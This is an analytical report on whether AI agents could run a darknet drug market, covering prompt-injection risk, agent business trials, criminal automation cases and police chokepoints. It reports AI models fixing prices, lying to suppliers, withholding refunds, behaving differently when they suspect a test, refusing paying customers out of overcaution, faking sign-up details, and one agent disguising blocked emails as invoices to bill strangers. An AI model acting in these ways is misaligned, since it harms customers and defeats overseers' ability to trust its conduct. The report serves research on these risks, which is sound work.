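Using a language model to run a site can create records that a human operator's private thoughts would not. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives whatever the agent reads, including users' messages and details of the servers. The average trial in Fu and colleagues' test used four million tokens, so even an hour of repairs can send a great deal of text through the developer's systems. Police can obtain such records. In 2025 Forbes reported on a US warrant that ordered OpenAI to provide information about a ChatGPT user whom investigators suspected of running child-abuse sites on the dark web. The user had shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent.

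The developer wouldn't receive this text if the operator ran an open-weight model, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it. But an agent running a market would still need to keep records for months. In Tian and colleagues' test, the agents started afresh every two minutes and relied on a saved workspace to know what they had already done. Police who copied the market's server, as the FBI copied Incognito's, might obtain a record of the business and the reasons for its decisions, though not necessarily the owner's name.

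If the agent also administered the site, instructions hidden in users' messages could put the whole database at risk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that tested this threat. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 attempts, about 3%, made an agent break its rules. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and darknet users can open new accounts and keep trying. Newer models may resist better, though the researchers found little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance.

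Some of the successful attacks gave people access to data that the agent should have protected. A customer might also get a market's agent to reveal secrets by questioning it. A human moderator may become suspicious when someone keeps asking about the servers, but an agent with no record of earlier conversations could be questioned by the same person thousands of times without detecting the pattern. The agent may not have its owner's name, but if it manages the whole business, it would need details of the site's hosting company and the wallet used to pay the bills. Investigators would need to check its answers, because models also produce false ones.

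Copies of an agent are likely to share its errors. If three moderators each had an independent 10% chance of missing a trick, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 cases, but three copies of one model might all miss it nearly as often as one copy would. In METR's tests of GPT-5, repeated runs failed every time on about a third of the tasks near the model's limit, which also suggests that copies share errors. Using a different model as a check might not help much, because Zou and colleagues found that attacks often worked on several models. Markets that relied on similar agents could therefore share weaknesses, and a rival or investigator who found a message that worked on one market's agent could try it on the others the same day.

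## Can today's agents keep a business going without people?

Because researchers can't lawfully let an AI agent run a drug market, the closest test is a lawful business, where an agent also has to answer complaints, pay bills and handle overlapping problems for months. Agents have now run simulated vending machines, a shop, a café and more than 20 small online businesses. The best models stay organized through a simulated year, but in the 2026 trials with real customers, no agent made a profit and people often had to step in.

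### A year with a vending machine

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. It worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the attempt as close to success, with some curious failures. Andon Labs also helped set up a vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated its agent into giving away all the stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

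Simulations allow longer tests and fairer comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make money. The model finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and stocks the machine from storage. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Models are scored only on their bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

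In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, roughly four times what the best model made. As of September, the top score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though the pace could easily change.

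For running a darknet market, an agent's endurance matters more than its skill at buying stock. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. But a whole run takes only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day, so it tests endurance only under a light workload. Incognito averaged 514 orders a day and probably had between five and a hundred daily disputes, each of which could take several messages.

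Cost would not be much of an obstacle. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Even a hundred times Astra's fees would be about 5% of the $1.5 million that Incognito earned in commission in an average year.

### Profit at the customers' expense

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026 Andon Labs published results for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vending Times (2026) reports that the models soon began to coordinate prices. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

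Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It once identified price fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law, but later proposed similar schemes. After dropping one deal with Kimi, it didn't tell Kimi for a week, TechFeed reports. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

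Reports disagree about which agent won. Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182, while TechRepublic writes that Sol won. However, Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,182 as Opus 5's score when it ran a machine alone.

For an illicit market, the refunds are more relevant than which model won. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six runs, while Sol refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. A darknet market's users can't impose much of a penalty either, and the operator holds their deposits. An agent that reasons this way about refunding a soft drink might reason the same way about returning money held in escrow.

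The scoring may encourage such behavior. The models are told that only the balance on the last day counts, so a good reputation is worth nothing after that. An operator who expects a market to close soon is in the same position. An agent told to maximize its balance by a fixed date might therefore run an exit scam even if its owner never asked for one.

However, models don't need to cheat to score well. The table shows the average balances of five models that each ran a machine alone, along with the conduct Andon Labs observed. Most of this information comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

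| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

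In one of the more elaborate lies, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

An agent's conduct can also change a lot between versions. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times, although its predecessor had colluded in every game. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, also behaved better and earned less than the models before it, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A market's owner could replace a fairly honest agent with a dishonest one overnight without changing the web pages users see.

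### Do models act differently when they suspect a test?

Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, but it ranked only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November, with $9,628. It had recognized the test, and 新智元 reports that it recalled details from the paper that introduced the benchmark, such as each product's fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected a setup when a supplier closed, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the result, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things.

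Suspicion of being tested can also affect a model's honesty. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

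In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, awareness of a test also appeared to influence a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

A model that thinks researchers are watching may behave better than it would in a real business. If it thinks the customers are imaginary, it may instead cheat more freely, as people do in video games. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has established whether models separate tests from reality the way people separate games from life. Andon Labs has tried to reduce the problem with "digital clones", simulations copied from its real shops (ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral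 Evaluation*).

On a darknet market, suspicion would often be justified, because some customers would be thieves or undercover police. But Fable 5.2's result suggests that distrust also hurts the business. An agent that treated every complaint as a trick would avoid some fraud but drive away honest users.

### A shop and a café

Tests in real businesses don't rely on simulated customers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and hired staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan,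 2026).

The dismissal in Stan's title came after Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written, a weakness that matters for any operator. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

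Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, has not made a profit either. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café has fewer than ten purchases most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs match or exceed revenue. According to ZenML, a Gemini model lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it.

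These shops have been open for months, so they test endurance better than most trials do. But each is a single business, with rent or wages to pay and goods to buy. Some of their losses may come from a poor location or a bad idea, and a skilled human might also have failed.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), dropped the physical premises used in earlier trials. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The trial began on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could create more agents to help. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact strangers to advertise (Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents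 Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it spent the least. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs thought was based more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Faisal reports that Astra also would not agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it rejected customers who were ready to pay.

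Neon was the most independent of the three, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. It made most of its revenue from printed funeral programs ($338) and reports that builders need for permits ($316).

A moderate improvement in selling might have brought Fable close to breaking even. Its five businesses together spent about $1,711 and took in $698, a loss of $1,013. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, while Faisal gives a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. If these had brought in the same average amount and cost nothing extra to deliver, the total loss would have been only about $70. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 11 sales.

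Agents with fewer rules did worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. When email services blocked an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it began sending its messages as invoices, because the payment company would deliver those. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had never ordered. Another agent was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row.

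Agents seem weaker in commercial judgment than in technical skill. Long time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks evidently don't guarantee commercial judgment. High benchmark scores don't guarantee good office work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

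### How far this carries over to a darknet market

A market operator's business differs from all of these in ways that would make some of an agent's work easier and some harder.

| Part of the business | Lawful trials | Darknet market | For an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | The agent buys or makes them | Vendors supply them | Easier |
| Income | What remains after costs | A commission on every sale | Easier |
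| Users | Buyers | Buyers and vendors | Harder |
| Promotion | Mainstream advertising | Forums and reputation | Harder |
| Fraud | Occasional | Constant | Harder |
| Payments | Banks, with courts behind them | Cryptocurrency, with no courts | Mixed |

A market's largest advantage is that it earns a commission on its vendors' sales. Much of the difficulty in Vending-Bench 2 is finding suppliers and bargaining with them, and a market operator leaves that work to its vendors. A market would also cover its model costs sooner than a café. Ten orders a day at Incognito's average price would earn about $82 a day in commission, and the operator would not have to pay for ingredients or a barista.

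Getting those ten orders may be the hardest part. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads, which a drug market can't use. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial relied heavily on unsolicited email, which drew angry replies instead of customers. A market also has to attract vendors and buyers together, since neither group will come without the other. But people already want what these markets sell. When one closes, its users look for another within days, so a new market might gain users without being good at promotion.

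An owner could also build a market first and hand it to an agent once it had users. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the model taking over a working iPhone app with only 61 users. After 24 hours, the model had improved the code and gained five users but earned no new revenue. The app kept working, which is roughly what the owner of an established market would need.

How well agents resist fraud is harder to judge from these trials. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers, but the model can switch to another supplier. An agent running a market would face many users who tried to cheat it every day and learned from each attempt. The Wall Street Journal's reporters emptied a vending machine for a story, and people who could gain thousands of dollars would presumably try harder.

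Without banks or courts, an agent would face less paperwork, but its mistakes would be harder to undo. Astra and Fable both hesitated over the forms and terms that lawful companies require, and a cryptocurrency payment involves fewer of these. Bottleneck Labs could void its agents' invoices before anyone had to pay them, but if a market's agent sent the deposits to the wrong address, nobody could reverse the payment.

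The trials also had more human support than their headlines suggest. Andon Labs holds the lease on Luna's shop, employs its workers and reminded Luna of its own policy. Somebody replaced the café's first model after it had lost $6,000, and Bottleneck Labs stopped agents that were harassing strangers. A market's owner could intervene occasionally in the same way, so these trials are better evidence about an agent that manages a market for a human owner than about one with no owner.

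### What a 77-hour trial can show

MMM-Bench showed that agents can choose a product, build a website, take payments and serve a few customers within days. The losses are weaker evidence about whether agents can keep a business going, because businesses run by people also tend to lose money in their first three days. With only five businesses per model, one lucky idea could also change the models' ranking.

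A trial this short would reveal even less about a market. Parcels take days to arrive, so most of the first orders would still be in the mail after 77 hours. Few buyers would have had reason to complain, and any two-week escrow timers would still be running. The operator would hold too little money to be worth robbing, and vendors would not yet have reputations to lose.

Short trials also cannot rule out rare disasters. The 15 businesses ran for about 48 days in total. Even if none of them made a fatal error, such as losing all its money to a thief, the daily risk of one could have been as high as 6%. A market with that risk would have about a one in six chance of lasting a month.

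Some failures also take time to develop. Luna wrote its attendance policy, and months passed before anyone noticed that the agent had forgotten it. If a market's agent forgot why it had banned a vendor, it might let that vendor back in.

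## What have criminals already automated?

Criminals don't publish trials of their automation, so the evidence is partial and comes from scraped data, surveys of drug buyers and an AI company's reports on misuse. Criminals have used ordinary software to sell stolen data and take drug orders for years. More recently, they have used language models to help build shops for stolen cards and to handle most of the conversations in a large dating fraud. None of these cases involves an AI agent running a multi-vendor market.

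### Shops that need no staff to make a sale

An autoshop can complete a sale with nobody on duty. Russian Market is a large site that sells the kind of goods these shops deal in. According to the security company Rapid7, it first sold remote access to other people's computers, then stolen card data, and more recently "infostealer logs", which are collections of passwords and other data that malware has copied from infected computers. Sellers offered more than 180,000 logs there in the first half of 2025, or about 1,000 a day, compared with Hansa's 145 listings. At two minutes per log, one moderator would need 33 hours to check a single day's logs, and so could not check them all without a program.

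Unlike most autoshops, Russian Market has several sellers, but three of them dominated the trade in logs. Its operator therefore has far fewer important vendors to vet than Lin did at Incognito, which had more than 1,800 vendors in total.

### Why stolen data causes fewer disputes

A file arrives seconds after payment and can't get lost in the mail, and the shop's records show whether the software delivered it. The buyer can also quickly test whether a password opens an account. The shop can often run the same test and refund the buyer automatically, but a moderator has no such test for a missing parcel.

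Some disputes remain, such as when a bank cancels a card between the shop's test and the buyer's first purchase. A fixed refund deadline can settle most of these. A seller may also secretly sell the same data twice, which is harder to detect.

Fast delivery also leaves the operator with less money to steal. If buyers had an hour to test their purchases, the operator would hold the money from about an hour of sales. At a 5% commission, that is less than the operator earns in a day. An exit scam could still be profitable if buyers kept large balances in their accounts.

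Drugs can't be delivered this way, but some sellers shorten the wait. *New psychoactive substances in Eurasia* describes sales in Belarus in which the buyer pays, sends a photograph of the receipt, and soon receives the address and a picture of a hiding place. Buyers typically had their drugs within one to five hours. Because nothing is mailed, no one can blame the post office for a missing packet, but a buyer who finds nothing still can't prove that the packet wasn't there. A person also has to hide each packet.

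### Drug shops run by bots

Televend, a service that journalists first reported on in October 2020, automated drug purchases on Telegram. *Exploring Televend, an innovative combination of cryptomarket and messaging app technologies* (Barratt, Lamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how each vendor had a "shopbot" that handled the whole purchase and a separate page on Tor for managing orders and customers. One buyer told VICE that getting MDMA from a bot "took a minute". The bots followed a program written in advance.

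Telegram also made the shops less vulnerable to the junk traffic that knocks Tor sites offline, because customers could still reach the bots through the app.

Barratt and colleagues copied Televend's listings every week in June and July 2021. Televend had about 4,500 listings at a time, a tenth as many as White House Market, the largest drug market at the time. Over the two months, 313 vendors advertised drugs on Televend and 1,418 on White House Market. Few buyers seem to have used Televend. In a survey of 15,513 people who had bought drugs, 0.73% had used it in the previous year and 11.3% had used darknet markets. But the survey began within two months of the first reports about Televend, and its respondents were volunteers, so it may understate how popular the bots became.

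Televend omitted most of the work that needs judgment, and this hurt its customers. Tom Robinson, chief scientist of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, told The Block (2021) that the service lacked the escrow and reputation systems of darknet markets, which led to "significant levels of fraud". Buyers did some of the missing work themselves. A Reddit user said that a group chat exposed scammers fairly quickly, and that good reviews from other sites helped to identify honest vendors. In a set of slides, Barratt also quoted the view that Telegram markets are easier to use but lack systems that protect both buyers and sellers.

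Televend closed within months of the study. Barratt and colleagues cite a September 2021 report warning of a security breach and a possible exit scam. White House Market closed at about the same time, so Televend's closure can't be attributed to its bots alone.

Similar bots now sell tools for cybercrime. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official at the security company Halcyon, calls them "unmanned storefronts", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe*. They also handle customer service and order tracking. Kaiser adds that sellers use a bot, a website and a forum thread as backups for one another, so closing one doesn't stop sales.

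### Two card shops built with help from AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a Spanish-speaking user who ran an invite-only site for checking and reselling stolen payment cards. The user maintained and improved the site with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One addition made the site switch automatically between three card-checking services. Anthropic judged that software like this would normally require a team of skilled developers.

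Agents do this kind of easily tested work well. Anthropic gives no sales figures and doesn't report that Claude set prices, answered customers or moved money. Its report also gives the same technical details for a separate case, a service that sold synthetic identities, so one of the two descriptions may be a copying error.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the other shop, which ran inside Telegram and sold card records along with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. Its branding imitated the French national police. Its French-speaking owner was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to release it. The owner used Claude to develop the shop, partly through access stolen from a hacking victim.

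Acquiring the goods was more automated than selling them. The owner used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Software sorted the finds into more than 100 categories as they arrived. Another suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

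Automating data theft could matter more for the future of autoshops than the shop software does. An operator whose agents steal the data needs no vendors, and so doesn't have to vet, rate or expel them. A drug market can't eliminate its vendors this way. However, Anthropic writes that people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken across the cyber operations in its report.

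Although Claude could write the software, the shop's owner still had to keep the operation's secrets and made familiar mistakes in doing so, such as exposing one server's address.

### A dating fraud with 4,700 invented people

The largest documented operation of this kind was a group of more than 20 dating apps. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, built them with Claude and then used Claude to play many of the people on them. The apps claimed that everyone was real. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more.

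The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. To match them, the studio would have needed about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day. Incognito's disputes would have required far less writing. Even 100 disputes a day, with ten messages each, would come to less than 1% of that volume.

The studio still hired people for what Claude couldn't do. The apps had about one real person for every three personas, and these workers made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine. The studio paid them per message, call and follow. Their messages were partly automated, since a smaller model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. A market operator would need fewer such workers, because vendors and buyers don't expect to see the administrator's face.

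In 2025 Anthropic reported on an earlier service, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that wrote messages for romance scammers. The scammers still asked for each message and decided whether to send it. At GTG-15001, Claude held the conversations itself and moved each one through a fixed series of stages.

Talking to victims is easier in some ways than moderating a market. A persona that answered badly might lose the studio one customer, but it had no deposits to give away. Its users also had little reason to trick it, while a market's users would profit from doing so. The fraud is good evidence that agents can handle many conversations at once, but weak evidence that they can decide who should get disputed money.

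Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A drug market's disputes would probably be harder to disguise, because buyers tend to mention what they bought.

### Was Molt Road a real market?

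Molt Road appeared at the end of January 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents would trade while humans only watched. Its creator called it "Silk Road but for agents", and it at first looked like a black market without people. *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026), written for the security company Vectra AI, gives the fullest account.

The early site had categories for contraband, weapons and documents. Listings included forged credentials, leaked training data and "memory wipe" services, and there was one request for the unrestricted weights of an AI model. The site showed dozens of agents and some trades. But daily quests rewarded agents for posting listings and completing sales, so the activity doesn't show that anyone wanted the goods.

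*The Autonomous Adversary* (2026), published by the security company Hudson Rock on February 1, warned that agents were trading stolen credentials and unknown software flaws on Molt Road. It included a picture of listings but no evidence of a completed sale. According to Cardiet, Molt Road had presented the listings as role-play and its credits as fake.

Little or no real money seems to have changed hands on Molt Road. The only published figures, 58 registered agents and $0 in settled payments, come from Wilson's *TaskBridge*, an undated post promoting a rival marketplace. Some tokens may have entered the site, however. On February 8, a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed that Molt Road's software could send out tokens while recording the withdrawal as failed. The poster reported moving the remaining funds to prevent further losses. Molt Road had not confirmed the flaw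 when Cardiet wrote about it. The next day, its creator relaunched it as a game about collecting items, without tokens or real payments.

Nobody has established how many of Molt Road's traders were acting on their own. The same is true of agents on Moltbook, where the site advertised. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents in two months of Moltbook data, but could not determine which were autonomous and which had people directing or impersonating them. Hudson Rock had reported nearly 900,000 active agents in the network's first week. Limits on what the researchers could download may explain some of the gap, but sign-ups are a poor measure of activity. Some of Moltbook's most alarming conversations, such as agents plotting human extinction, appear to have been largely fake, according to Fortune (2026).

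Even if every trader had been autonomous, a human would still have been running Molt Road. Its creator built the site, chose the categories, renamed them after a few days and later turned the site into a game, while the agents were customers. Ordinary software was supposed to handle escrow, and one commenter whom Cardiet quotes asked who would decide a dispute over code that worked but was inefficient.

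Molt Road's creator built it in under a week, which shows how quickly one person can now put a marketplace online. If the February 8 report was accurate, the site also shows how easily such a marketplace can mishandle money.

### How close do these cases come to an AI operator?

The table assigns each case one of the four degrees of automation: AI as a tool, agents as staff, an agent as manager, or no owner.

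| Case | Automated work | Work left to people | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televend | Taking orders, with fixed programs | Supplying drugs and running the service | None, as no AI was reported |
| Card store, 2025 | Programming | Apparently all decisions | AI as a tool |
| Card shop, 2026 | Programming and some data theft | Choosing targets and running the shop | AI as a tool for the shop |
| GTG-15001 | Most conversations with users | Video calls, prices and payments | Agents as staff |
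| Molt Road | Escrow, with ordinary code | Building the site and setting its rules | AI as a tool, at most |

None of the five operations had an agent as its manager. GTG-15001 went furthest, but it had no outside vendors to supervise. Open Measures found darknet sellers automating their work, but a vendor's agent doesn't control the market.

In all these cases, a person first decided to commit a crime or, at Molt Road, to imitate one. Agents might also turn to illicit trade while trying to make money for a lawful owner. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Financial pressure could change which tools the agents chose, and the harmful options included dark-web activities. Because the researchers supplied the tools, the simulation shows what agents might choose under pressure,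 not that any agent has started a market.

### What the evidence would miss

Both card shops and the dating fraud come from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. The company can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model on a private server, and it doesn't publish every case it finds. It describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, so they may make AI seem more important to crime than it usually is. The lack of an agent-run market among the published cases is slightly informative, because Anthropic would have had good reason to publish one.

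Security companies have a different bias, since they sell protection against the threats they describe. Halcyon found that posts about AI-powered tools in the criminal channels it studied rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. This increase in talk and advertising doesn't show whether the tools worked or how many people used them.

A model provider is also more likely to see a criminal service being built than being run. Anthropic's September report describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system used AI models on local computers, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. A market's owner could also use Claude to write the software and a local model to handle disputes, which Anthropic wouldn't see, so the two card shops may have been more automated than it could tell.

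The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against the existence of agent-run markets if such markets rarely come to light. Suppose ten existed. If each had an independent 10% chance of appearing in a public report, the chance that none had appeared would be about one in three. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about one in 1,000. A careful owner would probably avoid the large AI companies, which makes the 10% figure more plausible.

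Court records would not fill this gap quickly. The complaint that described Incognito's inner workings came more than three years after the market opened, and agents that can do much of an operator's work have existed for less time than that. If someone put one in charge of a market in 2026, the first detailed account might not appear until 2029.

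## Where can enforcement agencies break an agent-run market?

Police could act against an agent-run market without knowing that an agent ran it, and long before anyone published an account of it. They would need a chokepoint, something the market depends on that an outside party can cut off, seize or watch. Darknet markets depend on an operator, staff, servers, payments, ways to turn cryptocurrency into cash, vendors who send parcels, and users' trust. In 2017 Dutch police exploited most of these at once by secretly running the darknet market Hansa for about four weeks.

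### How Dutch police ran Hansa

The case began when the security company Bitdefender gave Dutch police information that led them to a Hansa server in the Netherlands, according to the International Drug Policy Consortium's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). Hansa's administrators suspected something was wrong and moved the site abroad. Investigators traced a payment to the new hosting company, in Lithuania. A wiretap gave them the names of four moderators and the login details for the staff's private chat.

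German authorities then arrested the two administrators, who told investigators more about the servers. On June 20 the Dutch police took control of the market. They had judicial authorization, according to IBTimes UK's *Hidden websites seized* (2017). They linked the Lithuanian server to one in the Netherlands and copied the database as it changed. They also had the source code, so they could alter how the site worked. The police switched off the encryption of personal messages and could then read buyers' street addresses, as van Wegberg and Verburgh explain in *Lost in the Dream?* (2018).

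On July 5 the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest darknet market, which had more than 200,000 users and 40,000 vendors. The FBI did not announce the closure, hoping users would suspect an exit scam and look for another market. Many moved to Hansa. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site that interviewed the leader of the Dutch team, described a "massive influx".

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches on Dark Net Markets* (Bradley and Stringhini, 2019) examines what people wrote about these events on two Reddit forums. In the first week, nearly half of the comments that tried to explain AlphaBay's disappearance blamed an exit scam. Of 132 comments about whether to keep trading, two came from people who planned to leave for good and seven from people who wanted a break. Users recommended Hansa, which the Dutch police were running by then, more than any other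 market, and only three comments expressed dislike of it. Its supporters mostly praised its multi-signature payments, which they thought would protect them from the operator.

So many people tried to join that Hansa stopped opening new accounts for a time. On July 18 it banned fentanyl. In about half of the comments on the ban, users called it hypocritical or contrary to the markets' libertarian principles. In the other half, users supported it, partly because they thought it would make the police less likely to close Hansa. The police closed Hansa two days after the ban and announced that they had been running it. A few users had complained that day about problems withdrawing money, but no one had predicted the closure in the comments.

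ITWeb reported that by then the police had passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol, the EU's police agency. According to The Next Web (2017), they also had about 500 Dutch addresses and had worked with postal services to intercept parcels. Officers were still using the data in February 2018, when DEA (2018) announced visits to suspected buyers.

Hansa's popularity on Reddit suggests that customers can't easily tell when a new operator has taken over, though people who post there may not be typical users. The takeover also exposed customers' addresses and orders to the new operator. Neither weakness depends on whether the previous operator was a person or an agent.

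Agents might have made the takeover easier. The Dutch police had to replace two administrators without alarming four moderators who knew them. If agents had administered and moderated the site, police who controlled the server could have changed the agents' instructions, and the site would have kept answering users in the same style. The police would still have needed to arrest the owner or avoid detection, because an owner who was still free might have noticed the change and warned people.

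### Staff who can talk

Moderators can identify colleagues, describe how the market works and let police use their accounts. A larger staff gives police more people who might cooperate. If each of Hansa's four moderators had an independent 10% chance of cooperating in a given year, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did.

Agents would remove most of this chokepoint, because they have no prison sentence to reduce by testifying.

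### An owner who can be arrested

Arresting an operator removes the person who makes decisions and may give police the operator's passwords and money. Dutch police identified the administrators of the market Bohemia in June 2024. Lahousse reports that police arrested two of them and seized more than €8 million in cryptocurrency.

Arresting the owner is less effective when an agent manages the market, because the agent could keep the site trading for as long as it could pay the bills. But an arrested owner may have good reason to surrender control, as Hansa's administrators did when they helped the police find its servers. The owner could use the agent's instructions and wallet keys to negotiate with prosecutors. An arrest would still be worthwhile, especially if the police had already found the server.

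### Servers and what they contain

Police who find a market's server can take it offline, or copy it and leave it running. The server's data is often more useful to them than the closure. In 2021 German authorities arrested the alleged operator of DarkMarket, then the world's largest illegal market on the dark web, and seized its servers. Europol used the evidence to prepare files on the market's main traders. Police then arrested 150 vendors and buyers and seized €26 million, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors.

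An agent might restore a seized site from a backup faster than a human would, which would make server seizures less effective at keeping a market closed. But the agent couldn't take back the seized evidence, which might include its working notes. These might reveal more about the market than investigators would get from human moderators, who keep much of their reasoning in their heads. The overall value of server seizures would therefore probably stay about the same.

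### Following payments

Bitcoin's public ledger records the time and amount of every payment, along with the addresses that sent and received it. An address is a string of characters with no name attached, and a user can create a new one for each payment. Analysts therefore begin by grouping addresses that seem to have the same owner. If one payment draws money from two addresses, for example, the same person probably holds the keys to both.

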